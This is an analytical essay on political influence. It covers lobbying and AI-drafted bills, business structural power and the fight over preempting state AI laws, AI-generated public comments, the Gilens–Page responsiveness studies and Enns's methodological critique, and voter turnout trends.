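Legislators have few staff and must handle everything from sugar to semiconductors. Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argued in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006) that lobbyists mostly help legislators who already agree with them, by giving them research, arguments and draft text. An aide who covers all of technology policy can do far more with a free draft and someone to explain it. On this account, lobbyists can influence policy without changing anyone's mind, because legislators make more progress on the causes that somebody pays to staff. In 2019 an investigation by USA Today, the Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity found that over eight years state legislators had introduced more than 10,000 bills copied almost entirely from interest groups' model bills, and that more than 2,100 had become law.

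AI could reduce this advantage, because a tenants' group with no lawyer can now draft a bill in an afternoon. But the draft may not work as law, even if it looks right. In *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* (Stan, 2026), lawyers who work for Congress describe repairing bills that staff had written with Claude and ChatGPT. The Insider's *Сотрудники Конгресса США массово пишут законопроекты через ChatGPT и Claude*, a Russian-language summary of reporting by Politico, adds that outside lobbying groups use the same tools. One example is a bill that defines a "state" as one of the 50 states, which excludes the District of Columbia and Native American reservations from a federal programme.

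In the last Congress, the 61 lawyers in the House office that drafts and checks bills prepared over 30,000 of them. In the first 60 days of the current Congress, the office received 5,623 requests, 72% more than two years earlier. Nobody has shown how much of that increase comes from AI. If the queue gets long enough, members may start introducing drafts that no government lawyer has checked. Groups with their own lawyers would then gain an advantage, since they could still tell a good draft from a bad one.

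### Investment as a source of power

A company can influence a government without meeting anyone or drafting anything, simply because the government wants it to invest. This is the structural power of business. Charles Lindblom, a political scientist, made the case for it in *Politics and Markets* (1977) and *The Market as Prison* (1982). It runs roughly as follows:

1. In a market economy, private companies decide how much to invest, where, and how many people to employ.
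2. A government can forbid a company to do something, but it can't usually order one to build a factory. It has to make building the factory worthwhile.
3. Voters punish governments for unemployment and slow growth.
4. So officials who are considering a rule that would reduce profits expect investment to fall, and votes with it. They soften the rule or drop it.

Companies can influence policy without making threats, because officials can anticipate that each company will cancel projects that become unprofitable. In the exit and voice game, an investor is a citizen who has a good exit option and whose loyalty the government values highly.

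Governments tax and regulate business all the time, so the argument is too strong if taken literally. How much power a company gains by threatening to leave depends on whether it can really move and whether officials believe it will. Jacob Hacker and Paul Pierson argued in *Business Power and Social Policy* (2002) that American business had more of this power before the 1930s, when the states made most economic policy and a company could escape a strict state by moving to another.

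Governments would lose a good deal if AI investment fell. The economist Jason Furman calculated that spending on information-processing equipment and software was only about 4% of the American economy in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92% of its growth. Furman pointed out that this overstates the dependence, because without the boom interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower and other industries would have grown more. Lenders are exposed too, having bought $30 billion of bonds from Meta alone in October 2025. Local governments can be even more dependent. Data centres supply more than a third of general revenue in Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of them.

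Politicians cite this investment when they argue for lighter rules. In November 2025 President Trump wrote that AI investment was helping to make the American economy the "hottest" in the world, and that overregulation by the states threatened it. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, he mentioned that the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. But his main stated objection was that the bill applied to models based on their size and cost rather than how people used them, and a year later he signed a narrower law. A politician who cites investment may be describing a real constraint or using the investment to justify something he already wanted to do. Telling these apart would require comparing similar governments that depend on AI investment to different degrees, and nobody seems to have done this yet.

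AI companies are also limited in what they can threaten. A company can build its data centre in another state, but a law about the chatbots it sells in California applies wherever the computers are. To escape the law, the company would have to give up its Californian customers. This helps explain why the industry took its complaints about state laws to Washington.

### The fight over state AI laws

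In March 2025 OpenAI proposed regulatory relief in exchange for working with the government, according to Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026). The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, has argued for a single national AI standard. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), it counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. CCIA also estimated that preempting state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. This is an example of Lindblom's argument, though the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions.

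The complaint about conflicting rules has some basis. At a debate in December 2026, Matt Schruers, who runs CCIA, cited laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they would need to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Small companies would find such conflicts hardest to manage.

But in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The administration then tried to get a similar result without Congress. An executive order that December set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband funds. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers and competition, asked for comments on a statement that federal rules already override laws like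 Colorado's where the two conflict. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state AI laws.

Pressure on individual states had mixed results. In Utah, Doug Fiefia's bill would have made large AI developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It passed a House committee without dissent. But in February 2026 the White House wrote to the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May, while Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department were suing over the original.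 In Connecticut, CCIA asked the governor to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it.

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a 269-page draft bill that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and, in exchange, required audits of the leading developers twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours. A safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In addition, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze.

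Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill in July, the FRONTIER Act, which would bar new state requirements for AI developers on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. After the Democrats won both chambers in November, Trahan published an outline that instead proposed "floor preemption", under which federal law would override only weaker state laws. If Congress gave companies 30 days to report an incident, Utah could still require a report within 15. This would do little for a company that wants one set of rules. According to Lau and colleagues, Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte.

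By early December 2026, the industry had spent nearly two years asking Congress for preemption and had not got it. This outcome roughly matched public opinion. In late 2025, a YouGov poll for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative group that opposes preemption, found that voters rejected it by about three to one. The group had an interest in that result, and preemption would probably poll better if described as "one clear national standard" than as a ban on state laws. But Gallup also found in 2025 that 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety even if development slowed down. In an NBC exit poll at the midterms, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice, though the poll does not show what policies they wanted.

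The setbacks for state regulation came in Utah's senate and Colorado's legislature, which get far less attention than a vote in Washington. This fits Pepper Culpepper's argument in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that business tends to win when the public isn't watching and often loses when it is. Two states are not much evidence, though. Utah's senators may simply have disliked the bill, and Colorado's legislators also had lawsuits to worry about. Still, the 99–1 vote alone understates the industry's influence.

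### Letters and comments written by machines

Citizens can also express their views between elections by writing to legislators or commenting on proposed regulations. Officials could once treat a large number of letters as a sign that many people cared, because each letter took effort to write. They can no longer do so if a machine can write a thousand different letters for a few dollars.

For *The potential impact of emerging technologies on democratic representation* (2023), Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether state legislators could tell emails written by AI from emails written by people. In 2020 they sent more than 7,000 legislators about 32,000 emails on six issues, some written by students and the others by GPT-3, a language model of that time. Legislators replied to GPT-3's emails less often, but only by about two percentage points. Offices often reply out of politeness,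 so a reply doesn't prove that anyone was persuaded. GPT-3 is also primitive by the standards of 2026, so any gap in quality has probably closed. However, legislators now know that such emails exist and may take all letters less seriously as a result. This would hurt people who have no other way to reach legislators more than it would hurt companies, which can still get a meeting.

In the best-known recent case, the air-quality board for much of Southern California considered fees on gas furnaces and water heaters in June 2025. Its staff expected the fees to prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths. The board usually receives a handful of comments on an agenda item, but more than 20,000 emails opposing this plan arrived through CiviClick, a company that advertises itself as an AI-powered advocacy platform. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution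 rules after flood of comments* (2026), the agency contacted a small sample of the supposed senders and five answered. Two had sent a message, and three knew nothing about it. Five replies are too few to show how many of the emails were genuine.

CiviClick's chief executive later told the newspaper that AI had not written the letters in this campaign, and suggested that the three might have forgotten. Five replies are too few to estimate how many of the 20,000 were false. The emails also don't fully explain the vote, which went 7–5 against the plan. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* reports that a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue if the board went ahead, and that about 250 people joined the meeting, many worried about costs. The case is good evidence that agencies struggle to check who is writing to them, but it doesn't confirm that AI-written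 comments changed a rule.

A second Californian case has firmer evidence of false names. *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (2026), an opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times, cites ten Bay Area residents whose names were on emails about clean-air rules and who denied sending them. The sender had used Speak4, another platform that advertises its use of AI, but could have forged the names without AI.

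AI can draft a letter for free, but this may also matter less than it seems, because a campaign that wants real names still has to find people willing to sign, and that was already the more expensive part. CiviClick contacted over half a million people to get its 20,000 messages, so about 4% took part.

Until September 2026, people could fake mass participation in federal rulemaking without any letters. The government's comment website let anyone who attached a file state how many people it represented, up to 999,999, and added that number to the public count. Marcum and Haddad tested this on one proposed rule, and the count rose from 310 to over a million by the next day (*GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, 2026). Journalists had reported 500,000 comments on a proposed change to federal grants, when the real number was about 164,000. The agency that runs the site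 has since removed the question.

A false count of comments can mislead the press, but it should not change the rule. The law does not require federal agencies to consider how many comments they receive, and they focus on the substance of the arguments (Marcum and Paine, *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, 2026). AI could therefore influence a rule more by producing a hundred distinct technical objections than a million copies of one letter, because agencies have to answer serious objections or risk losing in court. It could also help a residents' association write its first competent comment. In October 2026 a federal advisory body began studying how agencies handle comments. Its notice mentions "algorithmic tools" but not AI specifically, according to the National Law Review's *The Administrative Conference of the United States Seeks Input* (2026).

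### What disclosure leaves out

American companies that lobby the federal government must report every quarter how much they spent, which subjects and bills they discussed, and which chambers of Congress and agencies they contacted. These reports show, for example, that Anthropic lobbied on chip exports and children's online safety. But companies don't have to say whether they supported or opposed a bill, and as Exame notes, spending does not show that a company got what it wanted.

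Even the amounts are not fully comparable, because Nvidia uses the tax code's definition of lobbying, which includes lobbying in the states and appeals to the public, while OpenAI and Anthropic use the narrower one in the lobbying law. The lobbying law also requires a company to name an employee as a lobbyist only if they spend at least a fifth of their time lobbying, so a chief executive who telephones the president will rarely be named. It does not cover campaigns that get other people to write letters. The consultant who ran the CiviClick campaign in Southern California did not answer when reporters asked who had paid for it.

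Some of this would be easy to fix. Since late 2023 the European Parliament has required all its members to publish their scheduled meetings with lobbyists, and Congress could do the same. Agencies could ask anyone who submits comments in bulk to name their client and keep proof that each sender agreed. Structural power is much harder to disclose, because a governor who drops a bill for fear of losing a data centre may never have spoken to the company.

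## Whether policy follows the wishes of the wealthy

Donors meet more senior officials than other people do, and companies help to write bills, but this doesn't show how often a government does what rich people want when most people want something else. Political scientists have tried to measure that by comparing opinion polls with later government decisions. The best-known research concluded that average Americans have almost no influence over policy, and more than 8,000 academic works have cited it. But Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, makes a good case that the data behind it cannot show whom the government listens to.

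### Measuring responsiveness

Studies of this kind usually start from a simple equation:

Policy = α + β × Preferences + error

Each proposed policy is one observation. Policy is 1 if the government adopted the proposal and 0 if it didn't, and Preferences is the share of some group that supported it. α is the chance that the government adopts a proposal nobody in the group supports, β is the government's responsiveness to the group, and the error covers everything else. If α is 0.1 and β is 0.5, a proposal that 20% of the group supports has a 20% chance of adoption, and one that 80% support has a 50% chance.

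A positive β does not prove that the group has influence. If a government listened only to the rich, but the poor usually wanted the same things, β would be positive for the poor as well.

The political scientist Martin Gilens and a team of assistants spent years compiling 1,779 proposed changes to federal policy that pollsters had asked Americans about between 1981 and 2002. For each, Gilens estimated support at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of income, and the team checked whether the government had made the change within four years. People at the 90th percentile, whom Gilens calls the affluent, have higher incomes than 90% of the population.

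When Gilens analysed each income group separately, proposals with more support from that group were more likely to pass. This didn't show whose support mattered, because the groups wanted such similar things. Gilens therefore kept only the proposals on which two groups differed by more than 10 percentage points. On the 723 proposals where the poor and the affluent differed by that much, support from the affluent still predicted adoption, but support from the poor did not. When Gilens compared people with middle incomes to the affluent in the same way, middle-income support didn't predict adoption either.

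In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Gilens and Page tried another way of separating the groups. They kept all 1,779 proposals and used one equation to estimate the influence of average citizens (the 50th percentile), the affluent and organised interest groups, holding the other two constant in each case.

| | Estimated influence, analysed alone | Estimated influence, analysed together |
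|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Affluent citizens | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

In the combined model, a proposal had about a 30% chance of adoption whether very few or very many average citizens supported it. As support among the affluent rose from 20% to 80%, a proposal's chance of adoption rose from 18% to 45%. Business groups together had nearly twice the influence of mass-membership groups such as unions and the National Rifle Association, mainly because more business groups were active on each issue. Individually, the two kinds of group had about the same influence.

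Together, all these factors explained only about 7% of the variation in what the government did. On these figures, even the affluent were far from dictating policy.

### Early objections

In Gilens's data, the correlation between middle-income and affluent people's support for proposals is 0.94, where 1 would mean that either group's support perfectly predicts the other's. This doesn't mean that the groups agree on 94% of proposals, as a summary by the podcast Strength In Numbers says, because the correlation would be 1 even if one group's support for every proposal were 20 points lower. If the groups mostly want the same things, average citizens will mostly get what they want, whichever group is in charge.

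Gilens and Page accept this and call it "democracy by coincidence". Enns went further in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015), arguing that even where the two groups diverged, policy ended up about where it would if politicians represented the middle and ignored the affluent. Gilens replied in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”* (2015) that having influence is different from being content with what others decide. In *Reconsidering the Middle*, Enns agreed that coincidental representation could still be worrying.

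This is worrying because the wealthy and other citizens can stop wanting the same policies. If AI shifted a lot of income from wages to capital, people who live on investments and people who live on wages might well disagree about taxes and benefits more often than they did in the 1990s.

Another approach is to count who won when the groups disagreed. *When Do the Rich Win*, by Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, found that the rich won more often than the middle, but not significantly so. The inequality it found came mostly from the ability of the middle and the rich to block proposals that the poor wanted. In a similar count in 2015, Omar Bashir found that average citizens got their way on 47% of the 185 proposals where they and affluent citizens were on opposite sides. That figure may overstate their influence, because in these disputes they more often wanted no change, which is the usual outcome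 in American politics.

Bashir also argued that the combined model could badly underestimate the influence of average citizens. He generated artificial data in which they had substantial influence (0.41, compared with the 0.03 estimated from the real data), and the model's estimate was virtually zero about a fifth of the time. Gilens replied in 2016 that Bashir had discarded about 95% of the artificial datasets and kept those in which average citizens happened to look weak. When Gilens kept them all and corrected a second problem, the model failed less than 1% of the time. Gilens seems to have been right about the simulation.

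The model is also fragile because its result for average citizens depends on a correction for polling errors. Without the correction, their estimated influence is −0.93, which would mean that their support made a proposal less likely to pass. Gilens and Page thought this implausible and blamed errors that affect all income groups at once, such as those caused by a slanted question. They estimated the size of these shared errors from pairs of similar questions and removed them, which changed the estimate to 0.03. Enns points out that they must have removed too much, because some of the differences within each pair came from chance or from real changes of opinion.

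Enns then reran an earlier version of the model, which also includes the poor, with 3,744 combinations of smaller corrections. In 12% of them, the poor or the middle had significant positive influence. Another 44% showed significant negative influence, which Gilens himself considers implausible. The reruns give little support to the idea that average citizens have influence or, because the result changes so easily, to the idea that they have none.

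Gilens and Page used the views of people at the 90th percentile of income to represent those of the wealthy. They knew that these people were not an elite, since a household reached that percentile in 2022 with about $155,000, which two schoolteachers in Bakersfield, California, could earn together. But they argued that the group's views were close enough to an elite's. On 13 policy questions in a 2011 survey, the views of the top 2% of earners had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the top 10%, and only 0.69 with those of the average respondent. Gilens and Page added that a poor proxy would make the wealthy look less influential than they are.

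Enns tested the stand-in against a survey of Chicago-area residents with a median wealth of $7.5 million. Across 66 questions, the correlation between their views and the general public's was 0.67. Given the 0.94 between the middle and the affluent, it is mathematically impossible for the affluent to resemble these multimillionaires more than they resemble the middle. But the same two figures allow a correlation between the affluent and the multimillionaires of anything from about 0.38 to 0.88. The affluent could therefore be a fairly good stand-in or a terrible one. (The calculation also mixes answers to different questions, so even this range is rough.)

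### How dropping proposals can mislead

Enns mainly objects to the rule that kept only proposals on which the groups differed by more than 10 points. This rule can produce Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each part of the data disappears or reverses in the combined data. This can happen even though studying disagreements seems a sensible way to learn which group prevails.

Suppose a government takes the poor and the affluent equally seriously. Every proposal starts with a 5% chance of adoption, and each percentage point of support from either group adds a quarter of a point. Suppose also that proposals the affluent like more than the poor do get a bonus of 40 points for some other reason, such as weaker opposition from organised groups. Here are four invented proposals, all with a gap of 20 points:

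| Proposal | Support among the poor | Support among the affluent | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (the affluent like it more) | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| B (the affluent like it more) | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| C (the poor like it more) | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| D (the poor like it more) | 80% | 60% | 40% |

From A to B, support rises by 40 points in both groups and the chance of adoption rises by 20. The same is true from C to D. So within each pair β is 0.5 for the poor and 0.5 for the affluent. (It is 0.5 and not 0.25 because both groups' support rises at once.)

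If we combine the pairs and order the proposals by support among the poor, the chances of adoption at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% support are 60%, 20%, 80% and 40%. The best-fitting straight line is flat, so β for the poor is 0. (The outer two points count three times as much as the inner two in fitting the line, so the fall of 20 between the outer points cancels the rise of 60 between the inner ones.) In order of support among the affluent, the chances are 20%, 60%, 40% and 80%, so β for the affluent is 0.8. A researcher would conclude that this government follows the affluent and ignores the poor.

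The bonus causes the error because it goes, by definition, to proposals that the poor like less than the affluent do. These proposals tend to have low support among the poor and high support among the affluent, so the bonus hides the effect of the poor's support and exaggerates the effect of the affluent's.

Proposals on which the groups agree would reduce the distortion, but the 10-point rule excludes them. Adding one that 10% of each group supports and one that 90% of each group supports, both with half the bonus and so with chances of 30% and 70%, would raise β for the poor from 0 to about 0.3.

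Gilens's data have the same structure. Enns generated 1,000 artificial datasets that matched the real one, except that the poor and the affluent had equal influence, and applied Gilens's method to them. The method typically gave a β of −0.01 for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent, while Gilens's own results were 0.02 and 0.46. So Gilens would have found almost the same thing even if both groups had equal influence. When Enns added a term for the bonus to the equation, the real data gave 0.33 for the poor and 0.31 for the affluent.

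The method also gives odd results for other groups. Researchers who applied a gap rule to men and women found that policy had ignored women's wishes, or even gone against them. When Enns compared the parties in the same way, policy seemed to have ignored Democrats and independents for two decades. It is hard to believe that politicians could disregard more than half of the electorate for so long, even though Republicans held more power than Democrats in those years. With the bonus in the equation, β is positive for all of these groups.

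Enns warns against concluding from these results that the American government is fair. In another set of simulations, the artificial government followed only the wishes of the affluent or only those of the poor. In both cases, the corrected methods wrongly found that it also responded to the other group, because the two groups' wishes are so similar even after dropping the proposals on which they agree. Gilens's data therefore cannot show whether the affluent have more influence than everyone else.

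### What explains the bonus

Among proposals with the same support from the affluent, the odds of adoption were about twice as high when the affluent liked the proposal more than the poor did. Enns's critique does not explain this difference. In *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated…”?* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman suggested to Enns that this finding sounds close to what most people took from Gilens's work.

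Enns answered that this bonus for proposals the affluent like more than the poor do may not help the affluent at all. In 1986, 17% of the affluent and 6% of the poor supported cutting $700 million from Medicare, the public health insurance for older people. The cut counts as one of the proposals with better chances because the affluent liked it more, but 83% of them did not support it. Enns also doubts that politicians follow differences in opinion between income groups, because politicians don't have such detailed data.

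This answer is only partly convincing. A better chance for an unpopular cut doesn't help the affluent, but a better chance for a tax change that they want and the poor don't surely does. Still, the bonus doesn't fit the idea that politicians simply obey the affluent. If they did, the views of the poor would make no difference among proposals with equal support from the affluent, but such proposals did better when the poor liked them less.

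Something else must have favoured these proposals, such as business lobbying, politicians' own opinions or the influence of people much richer than the 90th percentile. If support for a proposal rises with income between the 10th and 90th percentiles, it may well keep rising above that, so these proposals could be the ones that multimillionaires wanted. Gilens's data can't test this conjecture.

As of early December 2026, neither Gilens nor Page seems to have published a reply. Enns thanks Gilens for comments on the article, so Gilens had a chance to object before it came out, but we can't tell from this whether he agrees with it.

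### The public as a whole

Since the income groups are hard to separate, Enns treats the public as one group and compares its influence with that of organised interests. Public opinion has almost no correlation with the positions of business groups (−0.07) and very little with those of mass-membership groups (0.13), so the public's positions are easy to tell apart from those of either group. The estimated influence is 3.11 for the public, 2.37 for business groups and 1.11 for membership groups. The difference between the public and business groups could be due to chance.

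Proposals with more public support were more likely to pass, even after allowing for what organised groups wanted. This contradicts the reading of earlier research that public opinion has no connection with policy. But the public includes the affluent, and the correlation between its views and theirs is 0.95, so a government that listened only to the affluent would produce much the same figures. Influence can also run the other way, because politicians and interest groups work hard to persuade the public to want what they already plan to do.

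A government can respond to public opinion and still often fail to do what most people want. Gilens and Page found that when 80% of the public wanted a change, it happened within four years only about 43% of the time. They attribute this largely to the many chances American institutions give opponents to block a bill.

### Evidence from Europe

If campaign money explains why policy favours the affluent, the bias should be smaller in countries where elections are cheaper and partly publicly funded. Researchers in several European countries have tested this by copying Gilens's design. They collected poll questions about specific proposals, estimated support at different income levels, and checked what the government did.

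*Unequal policy responsiveness in the Netherlands* (Schakel, 2019) examined 291 possible policy changes between 1979 and 2012, and *Affluence and Influence in a Social Democracy* (Mathisen) examined 603 issues in Norway between 1966 and 2014. Both found that policy was closer to the wishes of people with high incomes. *Unequal Responsiveness and Government Partisanship in Northwest Europe* (Mathisen, Schakel and colleagues, 2023) combined these data with similar data from Germany and Sweden, and reported that in all four countries policy matched the preferences of the affluent much better than those of people with low or middle incomes.

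Five countries with the same result look like strong confirmation, but studies that share a method can also share its errors. Enns lists Schakel's and Mathisen's work among the studies that follow Gilens's approach of analysing gaps. The combined study also uses a different technique, which puts support in the middle and the gap between the affluent and the middle into one equation. Enns shows that this is only the ordinary equation in another form:

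β₁ × middle + β₂ × affluent = (β₁ + β₂) × middle + β₂ × (affluent − middle)

The two versions of the equation make identical predictions in Gilens's data, but the one on the left gives the middle a coefficient of −2.8 and the one on the right gives it 2.4. Read alone, the first might suggest that the government does the opposite of what the middle wants, and the second that it responds to the middle. Rewriting the equation does not help to separate the influence of groups that want nearly the same things.

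The objection therefore applies to much of the European evidence. But Enns reanalysed only American data, so the European results may still hold under a better method. The size of the distortion depends on how closely the groups agree and how large the bonus is, and both may differ between countries.

*The Rich Have a Slight Edge* covers about 3,000 proposals in thirty European countries over nearly forty years. It reports that governments were more likely to carry out policies that the rich supported than policies that the poor supported. A comparison of success rates doesn't have to exclude proposals on which rich and poor agree, so I would give this study more weight than the single-country studies on who gets what they want. The comparison can't show whether the rich caused the difference.

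If the bias is real in Norway, which restricts money in politics more than most countries do, campaign spending can't be its main cause there. Politicians may favour the affluent because they are affluent themselves, because people with higher incomes vote more, or because governments depend on private investment. Limits on political spending would do little about any of these causes.

### Billionaires and AI companies

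None of this research measures what billionaires want. An ordinary poll of 1,000 people is unlikely to include even one, and the Chicago survey reached multimillionaires only because its researchers sought them out. That survey recorded opinions but did not track what the government did about them. Neither Gilens's original findings nor Enns's critique is therefore evidence of whether billionaires have influence.

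The choice of issues is nearly as limiting. Gilens could include only proposals that a national pollster had asked about. Gilens and Page note that this leaves out many narrow matters, such as a tax break for one or two companies, where a group may get its way because nobody opposes it. Much of what AI companies lobby for is of this kind. Few pollsters will ask whether a developer should have 15 or 30 days to report an incident, but the answer could matter a great deal to the developer. The data also stop in 2002, before super PACs existed.

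The finding about interest groups is more useful. Their positions predicted policy in the model that Gilens and Page used and in every version of it that Enns reran, regardless of how the estimates for the income groups changed. Where at least one interest group took a position, most opposed the policy change in 55% of cases and most favoured it in 36%. If AI companies are like other industries, they should find it easier to stop a new federal rule than to get Congress to pass preemption, which fits what has happened so far. But the data cover 43 large groups and industries, and a single company with a close relationship to the president may be different.

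A better study would survey very rich people about many specific proposals, including obscure ones, and then track what happened to each. It would also have to account for disagreement among them. In 2026, wealthy donors and AI companies funded two networks that wanted opposite policies on AI. A researcher who averaged the donors' views would find the very rich lukewarm about regulation, and could miss the influence of both sides.

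## Who votes, and how turnout changes policy

Policy may favour people with higher incomes partly because they vote more, so who votes matters as well as how many people vote.

### The fall in average turnout

Average turnout fell by less than three percentage points between 1975 and 2008, from 67.9% to 65.2% of the voting-age population, and then by almost ten points to 55.5% in 2023. These figures come from *The Global State of Democracy 2024* (2024), a survey of 173 countries by the intergovernmental organisation International IDEA.

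An average like this depends on which countries vote. If one country always has 80% turnout and votes in even years, and another always has 40% and votes in odd years, the average for each year's elections will swing by 40 points even though nobody's habits have changed. Averaging over 173 countries avoids most of this swing, presumably because a country's last result counts until it votes again. But every country has the same weight, and those that voted in 2023 included Nigeria, with 20.6% turnout, and Tunisia, with 10.6%, where most opposition parties had boycotted the election.

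However, these cases can't explain the whole decline. If turnout in one country falls by 30 points, the average of 173 countries falls by less than 0.2 points. It would take more than 50 such drops to lower the average by ten points. International IDEA also finds a downward trend in every region.

Turnout also depends on which population it is measured against. About 47% of Switzerland's registered voters voted in 2023, but they made up only 36.1% of the voting-age population. Most of the difference is due to foreign residents, who can't vote in national elections. Migration can therefore lower turnout as a share of the voting-age population even if citizens vote as often as before.

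For the same reasons, the 2024 figures are not good evidence of a recovery. Firstpost (2024) cites average turnout of 61%, but this covers only countries that voted that year, where turnout ranged from 28.8% in Tunisia to 98.2% in Rwanda. Rwanda's president won with 99% of the vote, so high turnout there is hardly a sign of democratic control. International IDEA's *Voter Turnout in the 2024 Global Elections Super-Cycle Year* leaves out countries classed as "not free" because coercion, incentives or fraud can inflate their turnout. International IDEA's *The Global State of Democracy 2026* (2026) lists freedom of expression, freedom of the press and the effectiveness of parliaments among the areas that have recently deteriorated in the most countries.

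### The high turnout of 2026

About 49% of eligible Americans voted in the 2026 midterms, the second-highest midterm rate since 1914, after 2018, according to preliminary University of Florida figures quoted in Political Wire's *Historic Voter Turnout Powered Democrats’ Blue Wave* (2026). In 2014, turnout was 36.4%, according to CBS News' *Record voter turnout in 2018 midterm elections* (2018). Even so, about half of eligible citizens did not vote in the 2026 election, which changed control of both chambers of Congress.

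Turnout varied widely by state. About 65% of eligible people voted in Minnesota and about 33% in West Virginia, according to final figures in Lakeland News' *Minnesota Led Nation in Voter Turnout During 2026 Midterms* (2026). The three states with the highest turnout, Minnesota, Maine and Michigan, all had competitive Senate races. Turnout rose by almost 13 points in Mississippi, which also had an unusually close Senate race, and fell to a historic low in South Dakota.

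Turnout also rose in several other countries. GZERO Media's *Why voters around the world are turning out in droves* (2026) lists Serbia, Israel, Colombia, Hungary (nearly 80%) and the German state of Saxony-Anhalt (a record 76.5%). It plausibly attributes these rises to the cost of living, fear of crime and anger at governments. But an article about high turnout will naturally leave out elections where turnout fell. In Britain's 2024 general election, only about 60% of registered voters voted, the lowest share since 2001. India's turnout that year was about 66% of registered voters, slightly below its 2019 record.

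Chile is also on the list, because turnout in its presidential runoff rose by almost 30 points as voters chose José Antonio Kast, who had promised to crack down on violent crime. But Chile had made voting compulsory again since the previous presidential election, which probably explains far more of the rise than crime does.

Turnout can also appear to fall when it hasn't. In Massachusetts, 2,749,609 people voted in 2026, about 3,000 fewer than in the record midterm of 2018. But they made up 52.6% of registered voters, compared with about 60% in 2018. In CBS News' *Near record-breaking number of people voted in 2026 midterm elections in Massachusetts* (2026), William Galvin, the state's chief election official, explains that automatic registration has added many people who would not have made the effort to register and are less likely to vote.

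### Why turnout fell for so long

Average turnout in democracies' national elections has fallen by about ten percentage points since the late 1960s. Filip Kostelka and André Blais (2021) studied these elections since 1945 in *The Generational and Institutional Sources of the Global Decline in Voter Turnout*, and attribute most of the decline to two causes, one generational and one institutional.

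One reason for falling turnout is generational change. People born later are less likely to vote than their parents and grandparents were at the same age, perhaps because fewer of them see voting as a duty. Turnout therefore falls slowly, as younger generations replace older ones. If an older generation votes at a rate of 85% and a younger one at 70%, turnout will fall from 85% to 80% once the younger one makes up a third of the electorate, even though no individual has stopped voting.

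The other cause is that countries hold more kinds of election. Many have added regional parliaments, directly elected presidents or referendums, and European Union countries also elect the European Parliament. Voters can tire of voting so often, and each election decides less when power is spread over more institutions. Kostelka and Blais also tested rising income inequality and economic globalisation, but these explained much less of the decline.

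So most of the long decline has causes unrelated to AI. If AI does reduce turnout, researchers will have to separate its effect from the existing trend.

The generational explanation fits the United States less well at the moment. Generation Z, roughly those born after 1996, has voted at higher rates than earlier American generations did at the same age, according to CIRCLE, a research centre at Tufts University. This could last if voting is a habit, as the political scientist Corwin Smidt argues in Michigan Public's *Five things we learned from voter turnout in Michigan's 2026 election* (2026). Smidt thinks a run of competitive elections in Michigan drew in people who then kept voting. But the elections stayed competitive, so we can't tell from Michigan whether people would keep voting if they weren't.

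### Who stays at home

In most rich countries, poorer people vote less. In the US Census Bureau's survey after the 2020 presidential election, about 81% of citizens with family incomes between $100,000 and $150,000 reported voting, compared with about 64% of those with $30,000 to $40,000. The gap by education is larger. Nearly five in six people with advanced degrees reported voting in 2024, compared with one in three of those who had not finished high school, according to USAFacts, a nonprofit that compiles government data. Some people tell surveys they voted when they didn't. Educated people seem more prone to this, so the true gaps may be somewhat smaller.

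In India, however, the poor have often voted at least as much as the rich. *When Do the Rich Vote Less Than the Poor and Why?* (Kimuli Kasara and Pavithra Suryanarayan, 2015) compared surveys from many countries and found that the rich vote more than the poor mainly where the state can tax the rich and parties disagree about redistribution. If AI made taxes on capital the central political issue, the rich might therefore vote even more than they do now. But they are too few to outvote everyone else, so abstention by the poor would still matter more.

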